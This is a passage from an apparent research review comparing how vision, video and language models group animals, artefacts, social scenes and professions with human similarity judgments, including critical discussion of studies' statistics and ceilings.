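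The remaining errors also differed between models. On triplets where VICE predicted that people would be nearly unanimous, the ImageNet classifiers and the models trained on unlabelled pictures were wrong 10 to 30 per cent of the time, even before any probe. The image–text models and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors on these triplets, and disagreed with people mostly where people also disagreed with one another.

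### Do models and people group animals for the same reasons?

A model can pick the same odd one out as a person while relying on different features. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for such differences in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024) by running the odd-one-out task on a version of VGG. They used the network's representations of 13 photographs of each of the 1,854 objects to choose the odd one out in 20 million triplets. They then fitted the same kind of statistical model to these choices and to 4.7 million human ones, which produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

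Two raters labelled each dimension as mainly visual (such as round or green), mainly semantic (such as food or technology), mixed, or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from the network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Other networks had the same visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP.

Similarities between objects computed from the network's dimensions correlated with the human similarities at 0.55. When the researchers matched individual dimensions, the best pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but even closely matched dimensions could differ in content. For example, both people and the network had a dimension for animals. The human dimension picked out animals consistently, while the network's gave very low values to some pictures of animals and high values to natural objects, cages and mesh. Photographs of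 animals often show vegetation or wire, so the network may rely partly on these to recognise animals.

Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time in 10 million triplets and recorded how much the probability of each choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for the network. In many triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions.

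Boster's account of folk biology gives a reason to expect models and people to agree about animals. Features of living things tend to occur together, so people can agree on how to group them while looking at different features. In photographs, background features such as grass and cages also tend to appear with fur and eyes. A model can therefore agree with people about most pictures of animals without having the same concept of an animal. The difference would show up in unusual pictures, such as one of an empty cage.

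This result weakens the case for convergence more than it weakens the folk-biology prediction. The prediction is about how often models and people agree, and redundant features raise agreement whatever their source. But if some of the agreement comes from where people photograph animals, the structure of living things doesn't explain all of it.

### Lizards among the plants

The visual bias is easiest to see in broad categories, whose members often look nothing alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example in their 2025 *Nature* paper on levels of abstraction. ViT-B, a classifier trained on ImageNet, could recognise a lizard but didn't group lizards with other animals. It represented them as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

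The classifier matched people 89 per cent of the time at the boundaries between narrow categories but barely beat guessing across broad ones. In Berlin's terms, it did well near the rank of the generic species and badly with the folk kingdom. People group dogs and fish together as animals, but the two share little that a network relying on appearance could use. The folk-biology prediction therefore holds for animals at some ranks and fails at others.

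The researchers corrected this with a method called AligNet. They reweighted a large image–text model's representation to fit the human answers about THINGS, which raised its accuracy from 44 to 62 per cent. They then used the reweighted model to simulate human judgments for about ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained other models further on those judgments. Afterwards, ViT-B's representations of lizards were close to those of other animals. More generally, pictures from the same broad category tended to move closer together, and pictures from different categories tended to move apart.

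According to the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, the training improved the match with people for three of Peterson's six sets of photographs (animals, automobiles and the mixed set) but made no apparent difference for fruits, vegetables or furniture. The sets divided the same way in the original study, with automobiles, which are artefacts, alongside animals, and fruits and vegetables alongside furniture. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect the reason is that THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles.

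Training on the human answers about THINGS also improved the models' grasp of broad distinctions more than fine ones. For an image–text model called SigLIP, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.71 on the mixed set, but only from 0.33 to 0.48 on average across the five single-category sets. Agreement after this training isn't evidence that models and people converge independently, because the models learned from human judgments. But it does show that models can represent the broad categories people use, even though training to label pictures didn't produce those representations.

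More general models have less trouble with broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues also showed the triplets to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that processes pictures and text, and asked it for the odd one out. It matched people on 61.3 per cent of triplets from broadly different categories, almost the same as the 61.9 per cent agreement among people. On triplets from within a single category it also scored 61.3 per cent, below the human figure of 65.9. The researchers didn't report these scores separately for living things and artefacts, so it is unclear whether animals still have an advantage.

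### How much of the gradient survives?

The evidence supports a high level of agreement between vision models and people about animals, but not generally higher agreement about living kinds than about artefacts. In Peterson's data, VGG captured on average 52 per cent of the reliable variation for the three living sets and 45 per cent for the two artefact sets. This 7-point difference is much smaller than the differences within each group, which are 21 points between animals and vegetables and 32 points between automobiles and furniture. It also depends heavily on which sets the researchers chose. Without furniture, the artefact average rises to 61 per cent, above the 52 per cent for living kinds. If fruits and vegetables are excluded instead, only animals remain in the living group, and its lead over artefacts grows to 64 per cent against 45.

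After reweighting, animals score higher than automobiles even on new photographs, which slightly supports the prediction. But the averages are still close, at 67 per cent for the living sets and 62 per cent for the artefacts.

The order may depend on how sharply each category's features cluster, as Boster's argument suggests, rather than on whether its members are alive. The features of vehicles may go together much as those of animals do. A lorry, for example, differs from a sports car in size, height, shape and wheels all at once. Designers can combine the materials and styles of chairs and tables fairly freely. Among fruits, colour, size and texture may also vary more independently than the features that separate a monkey from a fish. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured how strongly the features in each set were correlated. Someone could test it by measuring those correlations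 and checking whether they predict a model's agreement with people better than the distinction between living things and artefacts does.

Even for living kinds, these studies cover less than the anthropological research does. Peterson's sets contain no trees, and nobody in these studies asked experts on the animals to judge them. The participants were mostly online workers, who may judge unfamiliar species by appearance more than the Itza' Maya or bird watchers would. A network that relies on appearance might therefore agree more with these participants than with people who know the animals well.

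The results by category include little on natural kinds that aren't alive, such as water and sand. The closest findings, on the dimensions for liquids and powdery things, compare models with one another, so they don't show whether models match people as well on substances as on animals.

THINGS includes almost no social concepts, for which agreement between models and people is predicted to be lowest. Researchers built the dataset from concrete nouns for objects that people can easily identify in a photograph. This excludes citizenship and fairness, as well as most of what distinguishes an aunt from any other woman. The poor results for royal and sports objects hint that vision models have more difficulty with categories that depend on convention, but crowns and rackets are still artefacts. A model could therefore score well on THINGS and have almost any level of agreement with people about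 social concepts.

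## Do vision models see social scenes as people do?

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) tested vision models on 250 three-second clips of everyday actions. At least ten people had rated each clip on eight features, from the size of the scene to whether the people in it were communicating. The study therefore compares physical and social content using the same clips, models and measure. It tests only part of the folk-biology prediction, because it doesn't cover natural kinds, or roles and institutions such as judge and citizenship.

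### Physical and social ratings of the same clips

Garcia and colleagues tested 348 image models, 8 video models and about 20 language models. The image models processed seven frames from each clip. The language models couldn't process video, so they received one-sentence captions written by 150 people. For every model, the researchers fitted a linear probe that predicted each rating from the model's representations of 200 clips. They then correlated its predictions for the other 50 clips with people's average ratings.

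The table shows the vision model and the language model with the highest average scores. The vision model is a version of CLIP, and the language model, MiniLM, turns sentences into vectors.

| What people rated | CLIP, from frames | MiniLM, from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Distance between the people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Whether they face each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
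| Whether the action involves an object | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Whether they are communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Whether they are acting together | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| How pleasant the clip is | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How intense it is | 0.39 | 0.68 |

CLIP averages 0.74 on the three spatial features (scene size, distance and facing) but 0.41 on the two social ones (communicating and acting together). MiniLM averages 0.65 on the spatial features and 0.61 on the social ones. Many of the vision models predicted scene size as well as people's agreement with one another allows, but they did much worse on the social ratings. People agreed well on the social features too, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap.

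The results don't divide neatly into physical and social, however. CLIP predicted pleasantness, an evaluative judgment, almost as well as it predicted scene size. It may have relied partly on the setting, since a beach probably looks more pleasant than a hospital ward whatever the people are doing. And CLIP did only moderately well on whether an action involves an object, which needn't be social.

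Some of the smaller differences are also unreliable, because the test used only 50 clips. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55, and a correlation of 0.77 has one of about 0.63 to 0.86. CLIP's lower score for acting together than for scene size is therefore reliable, but its score for communicating is less certain. In a later study that dropped 26 of the clips and chose the model's layers slightly differently, the same version of CLIP scored 0.63 for communicating instead of 0.49.

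### Why do captions help?

The language models had a large advantage because they worked from captions written by people who had watched the clips. Someone who writes "two friends are arguing" has already done the social perception, so the language model only has to relate the sentence to a rating. The caption writers were also asked to describe people's "actions and interactions", which Garcia and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured social content. They are surprised that the language models didn't do even better, since captions of people communicating often include words such as "talking".

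The researchers altered the captions to see which parts mattered. Shuffling the words made no significant difference for most ratings, but it lowered the scores for scene size and acting together. Removing the verbs lowered the scores for communicating, while removing the nouns did not. So for many of the ratings, a language model could do well from a list of the right words, without representing who did what to whom.

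People probably don't make these judgments by describing the clips to themselves. Garcia and colleagues point out that people make many such judgments quickly and automatically. They also tested the models against existing brain recordings from four people who watched the clips, and no language model was the best predictor in any region they examined. The captions therefore show that vision models miss something people notice and put into words, but they don't show that people perceive social scenes through language.

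### Odd-one-out judgments of social clips

Ratings cover only the features that researchers think to ask about. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments of the same 250 clips from 245 people. Participants saw three clips at a time and were told to focus on what the people in them were doing. That instruction partly answers Goodman's objection that similarity means nothing until someone specifies in what respect things are similar, but it also means that the judgments don't measure how people would group such scenes without it.

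The researchers built a table of similarities from the judgments and compared it with each model's similarities for the 50 test clips, using the squared Spearman correlation as the score. The best caption model scored 0.134, and none of the vision models matched it before further training. An earlier report on these clips, *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments*, likewise found that caption embeddings correlated best with people's similarity judgments, followed by ratings of how intimate the people in the clips seemed.

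The best vision models were about level with the best caption models, though some prominent video models were far behind. CLIP scored 0.127 and a video model called X3D-M scored 0.124, both higher than every caption model except the top one. CLIP matched 69.4 per cent of people's choices and the best caption model matched 70.4 per cent, a difference of about four judgments out of 368.

Garcia and Isik then trained five vision models further on the human judgments, changing less than 2 per cent of each model's parameters. Suppose people kept clips i and j together and chose k as the odd one out, and let d be the distance between two clips in the model (1 minus their cosine similarity). The training penalty for that judgment was:

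L = max{0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2}

If d(i, j) is 0.5 and d(i, k) is 0.6, the penalty is 0.1, and it falls to zero once k is at least 0.2 further from i than j is. A second term favored model distances that correlated with the human ones across a larger group of clips. None of the training judgments involved the 50 test clips.

| Model | Original training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | predicting parts of videos | 0.087 | 0.172 |
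| V-JEPA 2.1 | predicting parts of videos | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | labelling actions | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| CLIP | matching pictures with captions | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| VideoMAE | filling in hidden parts of videos | 0.087 | 0.124 |

All five models improved, and all but VideoMAE overtook the best caption model. For V-JEPA 2.1, resampling the test pairs gave 95 per cent intervals of 0.016 to 0.080 before training and 0.109 to 0.216 afterwards, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. The gains for CLIP and VideoMAE are less convincing because their accuracy at picking the odd one out fell by about two percentage points.

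The models could have improved just by learning what a caption would say. To check, Garcia and Isik trained V-JEPA 2.1 the same way on similarities between captions instead of human judgments, and it reached only 0.123. Training on the human judgments also helped the model explain more of the variation that captions couldn't, though the increase was small, from 0.02 to 0.04.

### How close are the trained models to people?

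Garcia and Isik put the human ceiling at 0.213, which would put the best trained model at 81 per cent of the ceiling. This probably overstates how close the model is to people. They squared the estimated reliability of the human data, which is about 0.46, to get 0.213. But a perfect model's correlation with the data would be the square root of their reliability, so its squared correlation would be about 0.46. The limit for the full test is probably somewhat lower, because the estimate left out pairs that people had judged only once, but it may still be well above 0.213.

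The reliability could be this low even if people agreed about social scenes, because only 368 judgments involved three test clips, and they covered 637 pairs, with fewer than two judgments per pair on average. The odd-one-out accuracies are more informative. The trained TimeSformer matched 74 per cent of the individual answers, which a fixed model could do only by luck unless people largely agreed. For random triplets of THINGS objects, the human ceiling was 67 per cent. People may therefore agree about these social clips at least as much as about objects, although the participants were mostly young people at one American university who had been told what to attend to.

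Training on the clips also helped with PHASE, a set of animations in which two geometric shapes move around a simple two-dimensional world, helping, hindering or ignoring each other. Garcia and Isik froze V-JEPA 2.1, trained a simple classifier on its representations of 400 animations to tell friendly, neutral and hostile interactions apart, and tested the classifier on 100 others. Accuracy was 55 per cent with the original model and 81 per cent with the one trained on the clips, compared with about 83 per cent agreement among people and 33 per cent for guessing. The classifier learned from labelled animations, although the researchers call the result zero-shot transfer. The result is still striking because the shapes have no faces or bodies and the new training included only films of real people.

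### Where people stand and which way they face

Vision models may do poorly on social scenes because they lack a good three-dimensional representation of the people in them. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, tested this idea on 224 of the clips. They used existing software to estimate the positions of 45 points on each person's body. They reduced these to six numbers per person, three for the position of the face and three for the direction it points.

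The resulting twelve numbers for two people predicted the ratings almost as well as all 270 coordinates, with an average difference in correlation of 0.03. Without depth, the average correlation was 0.29 lower than with the full set of points. Depth therefore seems to matter, perhaps because two people who overlap in a picture may be standing several metres apart.

When Qin and Isik added the twelve numbers to the representations of 351 vision models, the average correlation with people's ratings rose for every feature:

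| Rating | Average gain | Share of models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Facing each other | 0.29 | 99% |
| Communicating | 0.15 | 92% |
| Distance between people | 0.08 | 87% |
| Acting together physically | 0.08 | 66% |
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 92% |

The large gain for facing is almost guaranteed, since the added numbers include the direction of each face. The gain for communicating is more interesting, because the numbers don't describe speech or gestures. But the gain for acting together is small, and a third of the models didn't improve at all. Acting together was CLIP's weakest rating in the earlier study, so the models probably lack more than position and direction.

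The models may also contain more of this information than the probes can find. The software that estimated body positions includes a neural network, 4D Humans, whose output describes people's bodies in three dimensions. Yet when Qin and Isik fitted probes to that network's internal layers, the predictions were worse than those from the average vision model. The network must contain the information to produce its output, but apparently not in a form that a linear probe can use when fitted to fewer than 200 clips. A low score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information altogether.

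### Multimodal models and film scenes

The models above are mostly small by current standards, and people can't ask them questions. Newer multimodal models accept pictures and text together and do much better at rating social scenes. Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, asked GPT-4.1 to rate 468 film stills and 234 short film clips on 138 social features, including personality traits, emotions and kinds of interaction. Ten people had rated each still or clip on each feature. The researchers analysed 136 of the features because the raters had seen no sign of the other two.

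GPT-4.1's ratings, averaged over five runs, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.74 for both stills and clips. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.59 for stills and 0.66 for clips, but an average of five runs can easily beat that. A stricter comparison is between the averages of two groups of five people, which correlated at 0.75 for stills and 0.81 for clips. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as good as five people at judging stills and somewhat worse at judging clips.

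GPT-4.1's scores for the clips ranged from 0.93 for crying to 0.27 for ignoring someone. It also fell well behind individual people on talking, whispering and yelling. The model received only eight frames and a transcript of each clip, and a transcript doesn't show how loudly someone spoke. Some of the low scores therefore reflect missing sound and movement rather than a poor grasp of social concepts. In general, the model agreed least with people on the abstract features that people also disagreed about among themselves.

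Films may be an easy test, because directors and actors work to make social situations clear to an audience. Unscripted behaviour seems harder. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models and panels of about 90 people could tell from 20-second extracts of conversations whether two people already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs did. All the pairs were discussing the same type of question, so the topic didn't reveal the answer. Most models did little better than guessing. With sound and video, the best model was right 66.7 per cent of the time and the majority vote of the human panel 71.9 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

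But the best model recognised 92 per cent of the strangers and only 42 per cent of the pairs who knew each other, while the panel recognised 75 and 70 per cent. Seeing the conversation as well as hearing it raised the panel's accuracy from 63.5 to 71.9 per cent, whereas the best model scored 66.7 per cent either way. Models thus seem to use visual signs of friendship less than people do. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) similarly found that seven multimodal models playing characters from the sitcom *Friends* used social cues less well when they received them as images than as descriptions.

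*Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) suggests that how well models match people's social judgments also depends on whether the answer is visible. A Gemini model designed for robots did better than GPT-4o-mini at detecting errors and competence in human-robot encounters, but worse at more detailed social judgments, which depend more on what someone is thinking or feeling. The two models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

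### Judgments of faces

Models agree with people on some social judgments about faces, which don't require relating one person to another. *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models' judgments of personality traits from photographs of faces correlate strongly with people's. It also cites work showing that CLIP reproduces American racial hierarchies and other social stereotypes. Agreement with people doesn't show that a model has judged anyone correctly, because nobody can reliably read a stranger's honesty from a photograph, and a model can learn people's prejudices.

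Judgments such as trustworthiness depend mostly on who is judging, so a model that matches the average rating has learned only the stereotype that people share. The same caution applies to emotional reactions. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* compared GPT-4 with 519 people on 48 measures of how videos and images made them feel.

### Is the weakness really about social concepts?

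CLIP predicted pleasantness well, and GPT-4.1 matched groups of people on film stills, which suggests that vision models don't have a general difficulty with social or evaluative concepts. Results on gaze also suggest this. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose multimodal models were far behind specialised ones at locating where a person is looking, but much closer to them at judging whether two people are looking at each other or attending to the same thing. The social task was easier for the general-purpose models, although it also needed only a yes or no rather than a precise location.

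Difficulty interpreting bodies explains more of the evidence, but it isn't limited to relations between people. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on displays that show people only as dots on their joints. The models chose from three descriptions of the action. With one person in the display, they were right between 34 and 41 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, while two human observers averaged 93 per cent. The models also did poorly on displays of two people interacting. However, they received only eight small consecutive frames, which may have contained too little movement to identify some of the actions.

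The models' training probably matters most. V-JEPA 2.1 nearly tripled its score after training on human judgments that never mentioned bodies, positions or gaze, so a few thousand parameters' worth of pose information isn't needed to explain the improvement. Training a network to label actions or predict missing parts of a video may do little to make it represent whether two people are comforting or fighting each other, even if it picks up much of the relevant detail. However, Garcia and colleagues found that image models trained in very different ways did about equally well on the ratings. But none of those training methods required a model to keep track of how people relate to one another, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a method that does.

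The fine-tuning results don't show whether models have particular trouble with social scenes, because training on people's judgments might bring a model's similarities closer to people's for almost any subject. Training on judgments about THINGS improved agreement about animals and cars. A direct test would train the same video model on equal numbers of judgments about social clips and about clips of animals or moving objects. If agreement with people started lower for the social clips and rose more, that would support the idea that the original training left a specifically social gap.

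## Do language models group social concepts as well as they group objects?

Photographs show little of what makes someone a judge, but text describes judges as readily as it does birds, so researchers can give a model trained on text the same test for professions as for living kinds. In one such comparison, the model's correlation with people's judgments was more than twice as high for professions as for birds, the opposite of the folk-biology prediction.

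### Birds, furniture and professions

The human ratings come from Russell Richie and Sudeep Bhatia, who used them in 2021 to compare models of similarity. They asked 365 people in the United States how similar pairs of words were. Each person rated words from one of eight categories: birds, fruits, vegetables, clothing, furniture, vehicles, sports or professions. Each category had about 20 to 30 words. Nobody compared words from different categories, so a model couldn't score well just by telling birds from furniture.

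Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, tested a word-embedding model called GloVe on these ratings. Their version represents each word as 300 numbers and was trained on about six billion words of news text and Wikipedia.

For each word, the researchers ranked the other words in its category by similarity, once according to GloVe and once according to people. They correlated the two rankings and averaged the correlations over the words in the category. They then repeated the test after "pruning" GloVe, keeping only the numbers that helped predict people's ratings in that category.

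| Category | GloVe | GloVe after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Furniture | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Professions | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Sports | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Clothing | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Vegetables | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Birds | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Before pruning, the three artefact categories average 0.50 and the three living ones 0.29. Professions, the only clearly social category, score close to furniture and higher than every living category. Sports are harder to classify because a sport is both a physical activity and a set of agreed rules.

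Not all of these differences are reliable, because scores varied a lot between words in the same category. If each category had 25 words, the gap of 0.25 between professions and birds would be about five standard errors, but the gap of 0.07 between professions and fruits would be about one. Even these figures are rough, because each pair of words counts towards the scores of both words.

GloVe almost certainly does worse on birds than on professions, but it may do as well on fruits as on professions. Flechas Manrique and colleagues don't report how closely people's ratings agreed, and less agreement about birds would lower GloVe's score for them. Even if the ratings of professions contained no noise, the reliability of the bird ratings would have to be as low as (0.20/0.45)², or about 0.20, for the corrected scores to be equal. Peterson's ratings of animal photographs had a reliability of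 0.90. For fruits, under the same assumption, a reliability of 0.71 would be enough to close the gap, and Peterson's figure for photographs of fruit was only 0.57.

A better explanation for the low bird score is that the categories are at different levels of generality. In the experiments Atran describes, American students found "tree" an easier level than "oak". If "bird" works the same way, comparing a robin with a sparrow is more like comparing two kinds of chair than comparing a chair with a table, so the bird ratings would require finer distinctions than the furniture ratings. Researchers could test this by running GloVe on kinds of chair, or on animals as different as a robin and a shark. The matching level for professions is less clear.

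Language and vision models differ most clearly on furniture. It was the worst category for VGG, the image classifier in Peterson's study, but the second best for GloVe. Pieces of furniture with the same use can look very different, but writers mention them in similar contexts. The people in the two studies may also have judged different things, since a photograph shows the style of a particular chair and the word "chair" does not. The models did well on vehicles in both studies, even though Peterson's set contained only automobiles. That fits the idea that agreement depends on how sharply a category divides into groups, whether or not its members are alive.

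### What people use to compare professions

The pruning results suggest why professions do so well. Flechas Manrique and colleagues removed each of GloVe's 300 numbers in turn and recorded how much the match with people's ratings fell. They then put the numbers back one at a time, starting with the most useful, and kept the set that matched best. They tested each set on a word whose ratings they had not used to choose it.

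Pruning improved the average score in every category, although the improvement was not statistically significant for fruits. Of the 300 numbers in each vector, it kept about 58 each for birds and vegetables, 102 for professions and 131 for vehicles. No number was kept in more than six of the eight categories, and 220 were kept in three or fewer. Peterson and colleagues had similarly found that weights fitted to photographs of animals were almost useless for furniture. Richie and Bhatia had also fitted separate weights to each category, but pruning makes it easier to see which parts of a vector matter.

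Flechas Manrique and colleagues tried to work out what the numbers left after pruning represented. For vehicles, words such as "drive" and "driver" were closely related to the main differences in the full vectors, but not to those in the pruned ones. People often mention driving when they write about vehicles, but it seems to matter less when they judge which vehicles are alike. For sports, the main difference separated team sports from activities such as running, walking and ballet, and was related to words such as "international", "federation" and "women's". The researchers conclude that people distinguish sports by how international and gender-inclusive they are. A simpler explanation is that people separate organised competitions from things they do for exercise or pleasure, and that news reports about competitions contain those words.

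The remaining numbers for professions were better than those for any other category at predicting how strongly people link other words to thinking and social life. Those for fruits and vegetables were best at predicting links to taste. The result for professions suggests that people compare them partly by the thinking and social interaction they involve. News articles and encyclopaedias describe both at length, so a model can learn how a nurse's work differs from a judge's without seeing either.

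The score for birds nearly doubled after pruning, so GloVe contained more of the relevant information than its original similarities reflected. Birds still had the lowest score, which may be because the text lacked information that pruning can't add, or because only a few hundred pairs of birds were available for fitting the pruning.

### Do newer models have the same pattern?

GloVe is an old and simple model, and most of the 77 language models that Studdiford and colleagues asked about the similarity of objects are much newer. The researchers fitted an embedding to each model's answers and compared it with one fitted to people's odd-one-out judgments of THINGS photographs. The comparison shifts, rotates and rescales the model's embedding until it fits the human one as closely as possible, a method known as Procrustes analysis. The score is the share of the variation in the human embedding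 that the fitted model explains:

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after fitting) / (total variation in the human embedding)

The best model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scored 0.49. GPT-5.4 is far more capable but scored lower than some of the open models. FastText, which like GloVe gives each word a fixed vector, did surprisingly well for its size. So a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how closely its similarities match people's.

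Studdiford and colleagues also report that alignment was significantly higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food, and that the order of the categories was fairly consistent across models. This agrees with the GloVe results, in which furniture scored higher than every living kind.

There are several reasons for caution, however. The foods included baklava, ravioli and margaritas, so their low score is weak evidence about living kinds. There were also only seven containers and ten pieces of furniture, but 31 foods. If the researchers fitted each group separately, as their description suggests, the smaller groups had an advantage. With only two objects, shifting, rotating and rescaling can always produce a perfect fit, however poor the model is. The advantage shrinks as the number of objects grows, but it could still be large for seven objects in a space of 30 dimensions.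 Finally, the graph's caption describes the values as errors, while the text treats them as variation explained, so it is unclear which categories did better.

In the study's results for individual objects, models matched people better on objects with more concrete names and on more typical members of a category, and worse on words with several meanings. Having several meanings could affect bird names in particular, since "crane", "swift" and "cardinal" all have other common meanings.

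### Colours and textures that writers leave out

In the THINGS study, people judged photographs, while the language models received only names. A model that has read about herons but never seen one may not know which other birds look like them. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how much a language model can learn about objects from text. They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B definitions instead of names, which avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

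The method uses the model as a reverse dictionary. The prompt contains example descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model has to supply the word "moon". The researchers take the vector that the model forms just before it answers as its representation of the concept. With 24 examples, the model produced exactly the right word for 89 per cent of the descriptions, so these vectors usually identified the intended object.

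Xu and colleagues used the vectors to pick the odd one out in THINGS triplets. Llama matched 52.4 per cent of people's answers, compared with 43.5 per cent for FastText. The human ceiling was 67.7 per cent, so Llama was about 56 per cent of the way from chance to the ceiling. One of the best ImageNet classifiers in Muttenthaler's study scored 52.8 per cent before any probe was fitted. Llama, trained only on text, therefore predicted people's judgments of photographs about as well as a classifier trained on more than a million photographs.

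Llama did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture. When Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the dimensions of the human embedding from Llama's vectors, the largest gaps were again in colour, followed by texture and shape. They compare this with research on people blind from birth, who infer the colours of many things and whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people.

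This helps explain why a model trained on text might struggle with birds, which differ from one another largely in colour and shape. But Xu and colleagues didn't separate the errors for living kinds from those for artefacts, and GloVe did better on clothes than on birds, even though colour and texture matter for clothes too. Missing visual information is still a plausible cause of the low scores for living kinds, but confirming it would require comparing the errors within each category.

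### Broad categories and typical members

Language models are much better at sorting objects into broad categories than at grouping social concepts. Xu and colleagues averaged Llama's vectors for the objects in each THINGS category and assigned each object to the category with the closest average. The result matched the human category 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for FastText. Animals and food formed clear clusters, and natural things were mostly separate from artefacts. Llama also shared some apparent oddities with people. It placed human body parts closer to artefacts than it placed other animals, and it placed processed food closer to living things, as earlier studies had found in human judgments.

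Vision models can have the opposite weakness. For example, the classifier ViT-B represented lizards as similar to some plants. A language model is trained on many sentences that treat lizards, dogs and fish as animals, so it can group them without relying on visual resemblance. It may still have less information than the classifier about which lizards look alike. Either type of model could therefore do better in a comparison between living kinds and artefacts, depending on whether the test needs broad or fine distinctions.

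*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found the same difference between broad and fine distinctions. It used 1,049 items from three classic studies of human categories by Eleanor Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Participants in those studies had judged how good an example each item was of its category, such as whether an orange is a typical fruit. The new study used more than 40 models to sort the items automatically into clusters, then compared the clusters with the 34 human categories.

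Adjusted mutual information measures how much a model's grouping overlaps with the human one. It is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. The average was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter a model and about 0.55 for its best internal layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. All the models recovered much of the human grouping, but far from all of it.

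The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues calculated how similar the vector for each item (such as "robin") was to the vector for its category's name ("bird"), and correlated this similarity with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that were best at separating categories were generally worse at typicality than the input vectors. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts efficiently but lose distinctions that people keep.

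That conclusion depends on a questionable measure of typicality. Writers may have more reason to mention that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which could bring "penguin" closer to "bird" even though people consider robins more typical. Many of the models also split items into pieces, and the researchers averaged the pieces' input vectors, which may capture little of an unusual word's meaning. A better test would compare each item with the average of the other items in its category, much as Xu and colleagues did when they assigned objects to categories.

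Typicality also varies between cultures, as it did for mammals between the Itza' Maya and American students. When Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, the match with the typicality ratings remained weak, but those ratings came from the original studies in English. A model trained on writing from many communities might differ from those raters on typicality but still group items into the same categories as most people. The results also combine living kinds and artefacts, so they don't show whether models match typicality ratings less well for birds or for furniture.

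### Which scores can be compared?

The table lists the main results. Only the first three rows allow a direct comparison between social and natural kinds, because they use the same model, task and measure.

| Domain | Task | Model score | Human ceiling | Safe to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Rating pairs within the category | 0.20, correlation (GloVe) | – | With furniture and professions |
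| Furniture | Rating pairs within the category | 0.46, correlation (GloVe) | – | With birds and professions |
| Professions | Rating pairs within the category | 0.45, correlation (GloVe) | – | With birds and furniture |
| Mixed objects | Picking the odd one out | 52.4% of answers (Llama 3 70B) | 67.7% | Unsafe: different task and items |
| Mixed objects | Choosing the closer match | 0.49, variation explained (Qwen2.5) | – | Unsafe: different task and measure |
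| Items in 34 categories | Clustering | about 0.55, overlap (average of best layers) | – | Unsafe: tests only category boundaries |
| Items in 34 categories | Judging typicality | mostly below 0.2, correlation | – | Unsafe: compares items with category names |

The scores of 0.45 for professions and 0.49 for mixed objects, for example, can't be compared directly, because the first is a correlation and the second is a share of variation. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.20, less than half the score for mixed objects. Even that comparison would be misleading, because mixed objects are easier to tell apart and the two studies tested different models.

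### Emotion words and other social concepts

Studdiford and colleagues came close to a fair comparison using modern models. They tested 213 emotion words, including "dread", "love", "alienation" and "rage", with the same procedure as the 128 objects. But they used the emotion words to check which features of a model predict better alignment. They don't report how high the alignment was for those words, so their results can't show whether models match people better on emotions or on objects.

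The answer may depend on how developers trained the model. Training to follow instructions raised R² by 0.135 for objects and by 0.235 for emotion words, after adjustment for other differences between models. The 0.10 difference between these gains is a little under two standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. But a researcher who tested only models without this training might underestimate how well the language models in ordinary use organise emotional concepts.

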